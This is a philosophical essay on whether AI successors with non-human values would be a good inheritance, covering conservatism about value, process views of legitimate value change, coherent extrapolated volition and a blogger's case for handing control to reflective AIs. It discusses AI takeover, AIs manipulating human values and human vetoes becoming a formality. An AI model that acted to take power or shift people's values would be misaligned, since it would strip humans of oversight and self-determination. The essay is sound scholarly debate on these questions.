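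Cohen bases the bias on two kinds of value. A thing has particular value when it is valuable as the particular thing it is, which gives everyone a reason to preserve it. Personal value depends on a person's relationship to a thing, such as a woman's relationship to her wedding dress, which she wouldn't exchange for a finer one. Cohen thinks human beings have both kinds of value. They are valuable creatures, and we have an additional reason to preserve them, "which is that they are us".

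On an imaginary island, people give strangers the best bed and the whole village attends every funeral. An outsider has some reason to want this way of life to continue, even if a kinder culture could replace it. The islanders have a further reason, which is that their grandparents taught it to them. If AIs took over the island, they would share the outsider's reason (the culture's particular value). But once the islanders were gone, no one would have their reason (its personal value) unless the AIs had grown attached to the place. Personal value probably better explains why people care so much about their culture, but particular value gives successors a reason to preserve it even if they feel no such attachment.

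Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity, but he did not want it to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has added plumbing and electricity without losing that identity, while a glass tower in the main quad would be a rude intrusion. Successors who kept most human values and added a love of symmetry might be like the college with electricity. But if a hotel chain bought All Souls, closed the library and kept the formal dinners, the college would no longer exist, even though a strand of it had survived.

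He would not want to remove all our bad traits either, since some are part of what makes humans the creatures we cherish. But keeping one valued thing can mean giving up another. Pugh and colleagues imagine a husband whose envy is ruining his marriage, so he takes a drug to reduce it. Similarly, people might have to give up some of their hostility to outsiders to prevent a war that would destroy everything else they valued.

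A more serious problem is that the bias would also favor whatever replaced human values. In the example, people who accept a successor culture worth 75 give up one worth 80 to them (60 plus the extra 20 for already existing), so they should oppose the change. But once the new culture exists, it gets extra weight too. If that is also 20, the new culture is worth 95, and everyone should be glad it replaced one worth 80. Bader doubts that merely giving existing things extra value can explain why we shouldn't replace them.

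Nebel (2021) raises a related difficulty in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. In Nebel's example, All Souls becomes a Christian rock label, and its fellows can reverse the change the next day. Cohen would surely want them to reverse it, but his principle gives them some reason to keep the label and none to restore the college. If humans regained control after a century of AI rule, the principle would similarly give them a reason to preserve the AIs' culture but not to revive their own.

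History may explain these cases better than mere existence. Pugh and colleagues note that if Michelangelo had only just finished *Eve* when he had an idea for something better, destroying *Eve* would seem much less objectionable than destroying *David*. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. Human values would then have an advantage over newly invented ones, but it might not last, because after a million years the successors' values would have the longer history.

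### The reversal test

A preference for existing values could simply be a bias towards the familiar. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had, and about 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

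Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. When someone thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad overall, we ask whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad overall. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level happens to be better than the levels near it. Otherwise we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Their main example is human intelligence, but the test also works for values. Suppose people give a stranger's interests a hundredth of the weight they give their own child's. A critic objects to successors who would give strangers a tenth, and just as much to successors who would give them a thousandth. The critic has to explain why a hundredth is about right. Evolution is not a good explanation, because it favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make anyone's life better.

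The critic could instead object that change is disruptive or risky. Risk is a good objection here, because people may be unable to correct powerful successors whose values turn out badly. Bostrom and Ord use a second test to set aside the disruption. In a version about sympathy, a poison in the water makes everyone slightly more callous, and doctors find a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more sympathetic than they ever were. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that few people are attached to the exact amount of sympathy they now have.

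Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that preferring the status quo can be rational. In the Bible, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job has reason to regret the exchange however wonderful the new children are. Nebel applies Cohen's principle to practices and cultures as well, so a change in either direction could damage something worth keeping. He says this only partly rescues the preference for the status quo, because the benefits of changing may still be greater.

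I think Nebel's reply works for people who say only that human values are theirs, because they never claimed that the present level was best. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is also less decisive about very large changes, and replacing most human values would be one.

But these people have to admit that they would have defended other values if history had gone differently. Romans could have defended slavery in the same way. Cohen would answer that justice overrides the bias, but many Romans thought slavery was just. So his conservatism needs a standard of justice that doesn't rest on attachment.

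### Work that others have to continue

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gives a different reason for caring about what comes after us. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. Few would dismiss it on the grounds that they wouldn't be there to see it, or add up the joy and misery it would prevent to decide whether it was bad on balance.

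Cancer research is his main example. A cure may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow could help patients only until the asteroid arrived. People who campaign for social reform, construct buildings or protect the environment would have similar doubts.

Much of the horror in this case comes from the violent deaths of people we love. Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* therefore also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity faces extinction because people have become infertile. Scheffler still expects "apathy, anomie, and despair". He concludes that, in this respect, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own survival after death.

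Some philosophers reply that plenty of worthwhile activities would remain, such as cooking, gardening and looking after friends. On this view, life in an infertile world might be as good as life in ours, even though its inhabitants would have something to mourn. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of Scheffler's book, suggests that the gloom might spread even to simple pleasures. Nobody can be sure, since Scheffler is predicting how people would react to something that has never happened. But his claim about cancer research doesn't depend on how people would feel, because the research would help far fewer people.

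If AI successors replaced us, they would have to continue more of some activities than of others for our part in them to still have a point. A cancer researcher's work depends on there being patients, so successors without bodies could share all her values and still have no use for her unfinished cure. But if successors lost every human value except a love of prime numbers, a mathematician's half-finished proof might matter more to them than it ever did to his neighbours.

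Jazz is somewhere in between. Scheffler holds that valuing something involves believing it is valuable, having feelings about it and seeing reasons to act on its behalf. Successors who stored every jazz recording but never cared to play one wouldn't value jazz. Successors who loved jazz and developed it in ways that would baffle a present-day pianist would probably be continuing it, as bebop players continued swing.

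Traditions also need people who take them seriously. If a thousand successors each spent 1 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year on the violin, together they would practise as much as ten full-time violinists. But if it takes 10,000 hours to learn to play superbly, each full-time violinist would need five years, while each of the thousand would need 500. Unless successors learned much faster than we do, a small group devoted to human music would preserve it better than a faint liking for it spread across a civilisation.

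Scheffler's argument is much stronger about the next few centuries than about the distant future. The cancer researcher would be satisfied if her work helped patients for 300 years. Scheffler accepts that human life will end eventually, and few people quit their jobs when they learn that the Sun will die. If humans remained for another thousand years and then made way for successors with very different values, most of what we do now would still have had a point.

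### Humans or human values?

Someone loyal to humans may not be loyal to human values. In his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens come to Earth and conclude that it would be best to remove us. Williams thinks humans would then have to ask which side they are on. His claim is about what matters to us, since he doesn't think the universe has a point of view. He also denies that favouring humans is like racism. He argues that racists usually make up further claims about the people they look down on, whereas "she's a human being" is a reason to help someone without any further claim.

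Peter Singer, who has argued since the 1970s that favouring our own species is a prejudice much like racism, replied that people also ask Williams's question in wars and ethnic conflicts, to shame anyone who wonders whether their own side is in the right.

Singer's reply is good against people who use loyalty as an excuse for cruelty, but weaker against people who simply resist their own removal. A man can refuse to give his kidneys to two strangers without thinking that he matters more than they do, and humans could refuse to make way for the aliens on similar grounds. But Williams's argument gives little support to human values as such, since he would want us to resist even if the aliens shared all our ideals and lived up to them better than we do.

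One opponent of AI successionism argues from love of family. She prefers her own relatives to strangers with similar qualities, and would not let anyone sterilise or kill them to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses it, and compares this to humans evolving from chimpanzees (strictly, from a common ancestor). She contrasts this with a case she rejects, in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over.

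The comparison shows that many of us care about more than how good the final generation is. But the two histories differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. If the llamas had left the chimpanzees a large forest and let them keep having young, the llamas' rise would seem much less objectionable. If the first humans had sterilised every other ape, their descent from apes would hardly excuse it. Much of our dislike of the llamas may therefore come from the sterilisation. Early apes didn't endorse their descendants' values either, since they had no idea what those would be.

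She says biology gave her this preference for her own kind. Another writer replied that biology also gave him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to resist it. A preference needs support beyond being inherited, but this one has more of that support than the urge to hurt people has. Most people who think carefully about their love for their families are glad to have it.

### Mind children

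People who welcome AI successors sometimes appeal to family feeling too. Hans Moravec titled his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him describing future machines as "ourselves in more potent form". The economist Robin Hanson also regards AIs as a kind of descendant. He points out that our biological descendants' values will also drift from ours, and asks why people fear this so much more when the descendants are machines.

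Descent can create ties between people with different values, but shared life seems to matter more. A mother can love a son whose politics she hates, but she also carried him, fed him and sat up with him when he was ill. Adoptive parents love their children without any genetic link, while a sperm donor may feel nothing for a child he has never met. The engineers who train an AI might come to love it through working with it, but a farmer in Peru whose forum posts were in its training data has no such history with it.

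Being caused by humans is certainly not enough. Nobody has to love the AI that fills the universe with molecular smileys.

Parental love has limits. Parents may visit a violent son in prison for years and still not give him power over his sisters. If AIs are our children, we may owe them care and a fair start in life, but that doesn't entitle them to everything. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* adds that most people want their own children to inherit the future. Calling AIs our children too is no reason to disinherit the children we already have.

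The same essay suggests that such ideas spread partly because they let people who build AI feel like heroes. That may be true, but it doesn't make the ideas false. People who would be appalled by AIs with strange values but are relaxed about great-grandchildren with the same values also still need to answer Hanson's challenge and explain the difference. They could say that they will love their children, who will love theirs, so that someone cares about each generation before its values become strange. Or they could decide that they have been too relaxed about their great-grandchildren.

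### Living alongside other values

We can love our own values without being hostile to those of others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants humans to be "nicer than Clippy", his name for the paperclip maximiser, both in how they treat agents with different values and in what they make of the universe. For him, being nice means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, even if we see no value in what they do.

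He does not want us to adopt those preferences as our own, or to satisfy all preferences equally, since some agents are sadists. He recommends respecting others, not enslaving them, and helping them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. Someone who thinks paperclips are pointless can still treat a being who loves paperclips this way.

Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and they spend their money on boxes of paperclips, which they stack in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He contrasts this with the usual fear that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow governments. Those acts cross boundaries that nearly every society defends, so people may resist them by force. But he thinks it is much less clear what liberal principles imply about peaceful beings who gain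 power and use it for things we consider worthless. He stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will be this pleasant.

This helps with the values of successors who already exist. If humans met a peaceful civilisation that made only paperclips, they could leave it alone and enjoy human life elsewhere. It helps less with deciding what to build. Before anyone creates such a civilisation, we would not be ignoring anyone's preferences by making something else.

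It also doesn't settle how much each side should have. Suppose the sect starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and doubles its share every ten years through hard work and thrift. After sixty years it would own 64 per cent without robbing anyone. People who loved human music and human jokes could strongly dislike this and still have no right to attack. They could try to persuade the sect's children, or make an early agreement that set aside some land and money for other ways of life. Carlsmith asks whether a society may tax rich paperclip lovers to help the many poor who prefer staples, and doesn't claim to have a settled answer.

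## When the way values change matters more than the result

Carlsmith's paperclip lovers could win over most of the world by persuading people's children, or by putting something in the water that made everyone love paperclips. The result would be the same, but most people would object far more to drugging the water. The process view, which judges successors' values mainly by whether they changed legitimately, builds on this reaction.

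On a strict version of the view, a later generation's values are a good inheritance if and only if every step from our values to theirs was legitimate. How much their values overlap with ours doesn't matter. Successors who cared only about symmetry, stillness, coldness and prime numbers could pass, as long as each generation's values had changed legitimately, while successors who kept 95 per cent of human values would fail if they had lost the other 5 per cent through brainwashing.

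The strict version, which requires every step to be legitimate, is hard to meet. If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being legitimate, the chance that a hundred steps all are is only about 37 per cent. Our own values would also fail if we included earlier steps, since conquest and forced conversion helped to spread many of them. A workable version has to start from the values people hold now, or let later generations remedy an illegitimate step, perhaps by freely examining the result and deciding to keep it.

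### Learning to love jazz

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for several weeks and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless value, so our unease about Elsa must come from how she acquired it.

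Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination. Daniel could have slowed down or stopped whenever he liked, but the cult had undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case is less clear. A video platform kept recommending jazz clips, and a few weeks later Finley was obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the recommendations served the company's profits.

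An AI could prevent legitimate change by doing its job well. Suppose a firm uses one to sort job applications by a fixed list of criteria. A human reader might realise from an odd application that the firm had been looking for the wrong sort of person. An AI that applied the criteria perfectly would reject that application, and the firm would never discover its mistake. If AIs managed most of life this way, people's values could stop developing without anyone deciding that they should. The process view therefore counts lock-in as a failure, even if it preserves every human value.

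### What makes a change legitimate

Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point. A more specific condition is that people change their values because of reasons, not manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, uses a test of this kind to identify people who have inappropriately adopted an AI's values. It excludes cases where the AI helped someone put an existing value into words, or corrected a factual mistake and the person's values changed as a result. People who gave up a method of fishing after learning that fish feel pain would therefore pass the test.

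This condition is too strict for small children, who learn kindness from affection long before they can follow an argument for it. It may also be too lax for a very clever AI. Suppose an AI knows a thousand good arguments on each side of a question and chooses which twenty to show you. Each one gives you a real reason, but the AI has decided what you will conclude.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment designed to make some participants' moral judgements stricter and others' more lenient. The conversations had lasting effects, whereas people who adjust their values to fit in with other humans usually revert within about three days. If the same technique can move people in either direction, the direction they move is little evidence of which view has better reasons behind it. However, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026)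 found that talking with language models shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus only temporarily.

Another requirement could be that people endorse a change in values both before and after it happens. As *Choosing for changing selves I* explains, someone deciding whether to have a child may expect parenthood to change her values, and it isn't obvious whether her present or later values should guide the choice. Requiring her endorsement under both sets of values avoids choosing between them.

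People can easily be made to approve of a change in their values afterwards, as the humans whom the Superhappies wanted to alter could have been. Requiring approval beforehand would block many good changes. Most slaveholders, for example, did not want to become people who hated slavery. Even a change that someone approves of both before and after can be bad for them. A lonely man who wrongly believes that nobody could ever like him might take a drug that removes his desire for company. He would approve when he took it and again the next day, but he would have made a terrible mistake. Approval also does not carry over from one generation to another. Each generation in the lineage that ended with prime numbers might have endorsed the loss of one value in four, but the first would have been appalled by the last.

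Reversibility is attractive because it lets people correct a change that turns out badly. But no one can unread a book, and few people want the abolition of slavery to be easy to undo. A reversible change can also become permanent because no one wants to reverse it. If successors removed their capacity for grief but kept a working switch to restore it, they might never want to use it, even over a million years.

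Finally, everyone affected by a change could have a say in it. Giving each of them a veto would have let slaveholders keep slavery forever. If they vote instead, a majority can harm a minority, and somebody has to decide beforehand who may vote. Often the beings with the most at stake don't exist yet, so they can't vote or veto.

### Reaching for a value before you understand it

Requiring reasons creates a puzzle about Daniel, because he can't fully see what is good about jazz until he already loves it. The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a solution in her 2018 book *Aspiration*. In a review of the book, Hartman illustrates her solution with Gina, a student considering a music appreciation course. Gina doesn't much value classical music, but she has glimpsed something in it and is dissatisfied with her present tastes.

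Under standard decision theory, which takes Gina's current preferences as given, she should take another psychology course. Callard thinks it is still rational for her to choose music, because she is acting on what Callard calls a proleptic reason. Gina understands part of this reason now and will fully understand the rest only once she has become a music lover.

Aspiration is usually slow. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, another review of the book, describes how people who decide to become parents first imagine parenthood and spend time with children, so the decision is only one part of a longer process. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* contrasts this with the assumption that a person makes one decision to be changed and the change then happens by itself. Humans would be doing something like what Gina does if they came to share their successors' values over generations of living and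 working with them, but not if they turned everything over to AI in a single decision and waited to see what happened.

Callard's account also answers an argument that nobody can create their own values. If a new value follows from the values someone already has, it isn't really new. If it doesn't follow from them, it seems to have arrived by accident, so the person didn't create it. Gina fits neither description, because she begins with a partial grasp of musical value and improves it through her own efforts.

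An AI can't acquire its first values by aspiring to them, because developers choose its training before it exists. Hartman similarly doubts that humans can be responsible for how their aspiration begins, since Callard accepts that it begins when people's surroundings put them in touch with a value, before they can control how they relate to it. If this lack of control made first values illegitimate, children's first values would be illegitimate too. But it does mean that the legitimacy of first values depends on how the parents or developers behave.

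### When a way of life ends

Peoples have had to change their values when the way of life that gave those values meaning disappeared. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear writes about the Crow, a Native American people whose life had centred on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. A Crow warrior could prove his courage by striking an armed enemy with a stick, which was one way of "counting coup". After the buffalo had gone and the tribe had moved onto a reservation, a man could still hit someone with a stick, but it no longer meant anything. Plenty Coups, the tribe's last great chief, said of the time that followed that "after this nothing happened".

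As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and a storm knocked down every tree but one. The chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others, lived in that tree. The tribe's elders took the dream as guidance. The Crow allied themselves with the United States and kept part of their land, and Plenty Coups later urged young people to get an education. Lear argues that he showed a new kind of courage, because he hoped for a good life that nobody in the tribe yet had the concepts to describe. This is close to a proleptic reason, but for a whole people rather than one person.

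Unjust conditions that the Crow did not choose forced them to change, but they used their own dreams, elders and ideas about courage to decide how to respond. So a change with an illegitimate cause can still include much legitimate development. If AIs took over most human work against people's wishes, people might similarly find admirable new ways to live, but the AIs' developers would deserve no credit for that.

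In his essay "Immigration and the Significance of Culture", Samuel Scheffler holds that cultures survive by changing. Immigrants have to adapt their traditions to a new country, and their arrival changes the country too, so neither side can reasonably demand that its culture stay exactly as it was. A Vietnamese family in Texas may still be carrying on its culture when its members cook with local ingredients, marry people from other backgrounds and argue about which customs to keep. If Scheffler is right, no living culture would pass a test that counted every lost custom as a failure of inheritance. But a government that banned the family's language and took away its children would also change the culture, so we still need conditions to distinguish the two kinds of change.

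### Asking what people would want

A process standard can also apply to changes in values that are only predicted. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where these predicted wishes agreed, rather than follow a list of moral principles.

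In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would ask for box B. Fred also plans to kill Steve. He tells himself that he is protecting other people, but he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred were more the person he wished to be, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve among the things Fred really wants.

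The AI would keep track of three ways in which a prediction could be unreliable:

- Spread is how far the prediction remains open, for instance because chance events would decide what someone came to want.
- Muddle is how far someone's wishes contradict each other, as when a person would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

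Yudkowsky wanted warnings from our distant future selves to count for more than their positive instructions. If there is an 80 per cent chance that those selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He later decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting procedure, because the procedure should be able to replace itself with whatever humanity would prefer.

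Coherent extrapolated volition is a process standard because it specifies how to find the values and leaves their content open. But it differs a lot from Daniel's weeks of listening, because nobody goes through the steps and the AI replaces people's say with a forecast of what they would say. Yudkowsky thinks humans shouldn't treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should stop there, because humans predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for people's own good. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI because he thinks humanity needs emergency help, and he expects direct voting to take over as people grow wiser. The proposal is much easier to accept as a temporary measure than as a permanent form of government.

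### Why listen to an idealised self

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges theories that make values depend on people's responses but count only the responses they would have under better conditions. Defenders of these theories need a reason to prefer the idealised response to the actual one. The natural reason is that better conditions help people track the truth, just as we trust a working watch over a broken one because there is a correct time for it to match. But defenders can't use that reason, because on their theories there is no independent truth about value to track. Enoch renewed the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to the philosopher David Sobel.

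One answer is that people want things as they really are. Fred wants the diamond, not whatever is in box A, so giving him box B respects the desire he already has. This answer works well for mistakes about facts but less well for changes in character, because a kinder and more patient Fred might want different things without having corrected any mistake. Yudkowsky can partly avoid the challenge, since he says coherent extrapolated volition has no moral authority and recommends it as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own errors on everyone else.

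One of the related problems Joe Carlsmith raises about idealised values is circularity. If the right way to idealise our values is the one we would choose after idealising them, we need the answer before we can begin. Yudkowsky's solution is to start with improvements we can describe without settling what wisdom is, such as knowing more and thinking faster. The resulting person can then choose a definition of wisdom, and the process can be repeated. But different first steps might lead to different definitions.

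Carlsmith also worries that idealising may not give a single answer and that it makes people too passive, as if they had to wait for an imaginary being to tell them what they care about. He ends up with the more modest position that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give to various imagined versions of themselves. On this account, your idealised self is more like an adviser whose advice you can reject.

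Gina presents a different difficulty. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) argues that a person can't reach proleptic reasons by reasoning from her present desires, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values she already has. An AI that worked only from Gina's current wishes would therefore miss the love of music she could develop. Yudkowsky's AI would also try to predict what she would learn as she grew up, so it might discover that she would come to love Mozart. But it might find that she would have loved sculpture instead if a different course had fitted her timetable. Her real values would then depend on accidents that haven't happened yet, which is what Yudkowsky means by spread.

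### Handing off to AIs that reflect

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for an eventual handoff to AIs that change their own values in response to good moral arguments. If there are moral truths, the AIs would try to find them and act on them. If there aren't, they would act on a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of all people would end up accepting the total view, 30 per cent a person-affecting view and 20 per cent a critical-level view, the AIs would decide as a parliament with those shares of seats would.

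Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs could be more virtuous than humans, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. AIs could also be much more intelligent, and could make decisions quickly when humans would decide too late. It wouldn't be enough for AIs to advise humans, because people tend to ignore moral arguments that seem strange, such as those about the suffering of wild animals. Before handing decisions over to AIs, people would need strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming. The AIs would also have to be coherent, good at philosophy and unwilling to lock in their values, and would have to prove themselves on smaller tasks such as running a company.

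Much of the essay's case for urgency depends on its guesses about what is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a good compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If so, a handoff with a 1 per cent chance of producing the best world would be better than the unguided world, even if it were otherwise worthless. Anyone who thinks a free and comfortable human future would be most of what we could hope for will reject these numbers.

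One likely objection is that reflective AIs might reach conclusions that humans would find alien. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a dilemma:

1. Over very long periods, values either stay roughly the same or change greatly.
2. Keeping them the same would require lock-in, which would be terrible. Imagine that the ancient Egyptians had forced their values on every later society.
3. If values change greatly, the distant future will be alien to us whoever is in charge.
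4. The prospect of alien values is therefore no special reason to keep reflective AIs out of power.

This is a good reply to people who object only because the resulting values are strange. It is less effective against the process view, on which it matters how those values came about. Children's values will differ from their parents' no matter who raises them, but parents still have good reason to keep a child away from Elsa's cult.

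Bentham's Bulldog describes four possible futures: humans stay in charge, AIs lock in something like our current values, AIs gain power without anyone guiding their values, or reflective AIs take charge. He dismisses the first partly because human values "are likely to drift massively". But drift, in the strict sense, is change that nobody chose and no reasoning guided. The abolition of slavery changed people's values enormously, and argument and protest had a lot to do with it, as did economics and war. If humans kept changing their values this way, with AIs as advisers, the result would be neither lock-in nor mere drift. Bentham's Bulldog leaves out this option because he treats all great changes under human control as the same.

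Bentham's Bulldog partly answers this by arguing that if humans did change their values through better reflection, their distant descendants' values would also look strange to us, so human control would lose the advantage of familiarity. That is true, but people would still have changed their values themselves, which is an advantage in its own right for someone who cares about self-determination. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions, so much of the disagreement between them is about whether participation also matters for its own sake.

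The option also has to be practical. AIs may think so much faster than humans that human control becomes a formality, and competition may change values regardless of who is nominally in charge. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over wise AIs to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is imperfect because chess players agree on what counts as winning. A patient can refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more, partly because they may disagree about what would make the rest of the patient's life worth living. A veto would also stop some good decisions, so it is better suited to preventing disaster than to reaching the best future.

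Another way out of the dilemma is to keep the most important human values fixed and let the others change. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this amounts to giving humans the nearby part of space and AIs the rest. But the two proposals differ, because a ban on torture would fix one value across the universe and leave nearly everything else open, while dividing space would fix all our values in one small region.

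Bentham's Bulldog would also like an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. That would be difficult if people handed off by giving AIs political rights, as the essay suggests. Once AIs greatly outnumbered humans, people could regain control only by persuading the AIs to give it up or by taking away their votes. If the AIs deserved those votes, taking them away would be a serious wrong. A trial period before AIs get full political rights would be easier to reverse, but the AIs would have no say in the meantime.

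### Careful people who end up far apart

The parliament of views depends on what people would believe after reflection, and there may be no single answer. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be near each other, but if they walk 100 miles, even slightly different headings can leave them far apart. People today mostly agree that health and wealth are good, but they have barely begun to reflect, so their views could still diverge widely.

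We can see what might keep them together with a simple model. Two people start at the same point on a line, and each repeatedly steps one unit left or right at random. In the last column of the table, each person also moves a tenth of the way back to the starting point before every step. The distances are root-mean-square averages.

| Steps each person takes | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with a common pull |
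|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 3.2 |

More reflection moves people's values further apart unless something draws them together, in which case it eventually makes little difference to how far apart they are. Moral truths could draw them together if careful people respond to those truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough, since people might learn what morality requires and not want to do it. Even if you expected that after countless years of reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests deserved special weight, you might still buy your partner a birthday present now.

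If there are no moral truths, a shared human nature might still pull people towards similar views, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this pull is far too weak to settle the details. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, or what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. People also have to choose how to reflect. One might trust strong intuitions while another prefers simple theories, and one might refuse to move as far from her original views as the other. Advanced AI could let each of them simulate millions of years of reflection, but they would be simulating different processes.

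This is a serious problem for the parliament. One method of reflection might give the total view half the seats and the critical-level view a fifth, while another might reverse those shares. Whoever chose the method would largely decide which view governed. The same problem affects one of Bentham's Bulldog's safeguards against a power grab, handing off only if leading AIs from different companies agree on a plan. The AIs might never agree, or they might agree mainly because their developers had trained them on similar text.

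Divergence is less of a problem for the process view, since two civilisations with very different values could both be good successors if they arrived at their values through a good process. But the view doesn't help resolve conflicts between them, such as when one wants to fill a galaxy with music and the other wants to keep it silent.

### Good processes, bad results

A process could meet every reasonable condition and still have a terrible result. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are nice or would become nice after reflection. The other 80 per cent might approve a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent beings, because they would lose nothing by it. He admits that coherent extrapolated volition, as he then understood it, could lead to this. He still wouldn't alter the procedure to rule it out, because he thinks programmers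 who did that would be taking over humanity's decision.

A defender of the process view could say that people who had really reflected would never approve such a rule, so the process must have gone wrong. But that uses the result to judge the process. Otherwise, the defender has to accept the torture as part of a good inheritance, which hardly anyone would do. Giving the victims a vote would help, but they don't exist when the others make the rule.

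Yudkowsky also considers having a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could switch the AI off or try a different procedure, though he thinks they should get about three tries at most. The limit would stop them from trying procedures until one produced a future they happened to like.

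The Last Judge would face a hard task. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Abolitionists might be delighted that slavery had ended, but many would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us. So a judge should not reject a future just because it is shocking. Beings in agony are a much better reason to reject one than unfamiliar marriages, but a judge who relies on that difference is relying on values about results.

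A bad process can also lead to good values. Ammann accepts that her standard would usually forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, because nobody would have chosen to change. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several real examples of change under pressure. Britain pushed other countries into abolishing the slave trade. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

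The strict process view implies that democratic values in Germany and Japan today are a bad inheritance, which seems absurd. More plausibly, later generations made those values legitimate by mostly keeping democracy when they could hear other views and vote for other parties. The Mormon case is less clear, because people who grow up in a church that condemns polygamy will tend to condemn it too, so their approval of the change is partly a product of the original pressure. Approval counts for more when people have had a real chance to consider the alternative. But we would never have asked whether a good process could redeem these changes unless we already thought the results were good, or at least worth keeping.

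### Whose idea of a good process?

The conditions for legitimate change are themselves human values, and not all humans share them. Many believers would consider a revelation from God a better reason to change their values than any argument, while a secular philosopher might not count it as a reason. Callard's account also assumes a value. According to Hartman, she thinks that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because aspiration aims at what is good. But a young man could admire gangsters, study them patiently and gradually come to love their way of life, just as Gina came to love music. We can deny that he is aspiring only by judging that the life he wants is not good.

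If the conditions may also change, as long as they change legitimately, then successors could hold an honest debate, vote fairly to stop having honest debates, and then change their values however they liked. Yudkowsky faces a similar choice about rights. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes might include a Bill of Rights that binds every later system, but he refuses to write one into the AI himself because he thinks at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong.

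Making the conditions permanent prevents successors from voting them away, but it turns the process view into a fixed-core view with a small core. Successors could still lose interest in friendship, music and jokes. But if we had misunderstood manipulation or left out some group that deserved a say, later generations could struggle to correct the mistake. The successors would also have to care about the conditions, because nobody else could enforce them after a permanent handoff, so respect for reasons and for other people's consent would have to last through every later change in their values.

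## Human-like values that arise again through competition

If competition produced human values such as affection once, it might produce them again among AIs, even AIs that had learned nothing from us. Yudkowsky doubts that successors would ever regain a human value they had lost, since none of them would want it back, but affection first evolved without anyone wanting it.

### The same affection from two sources

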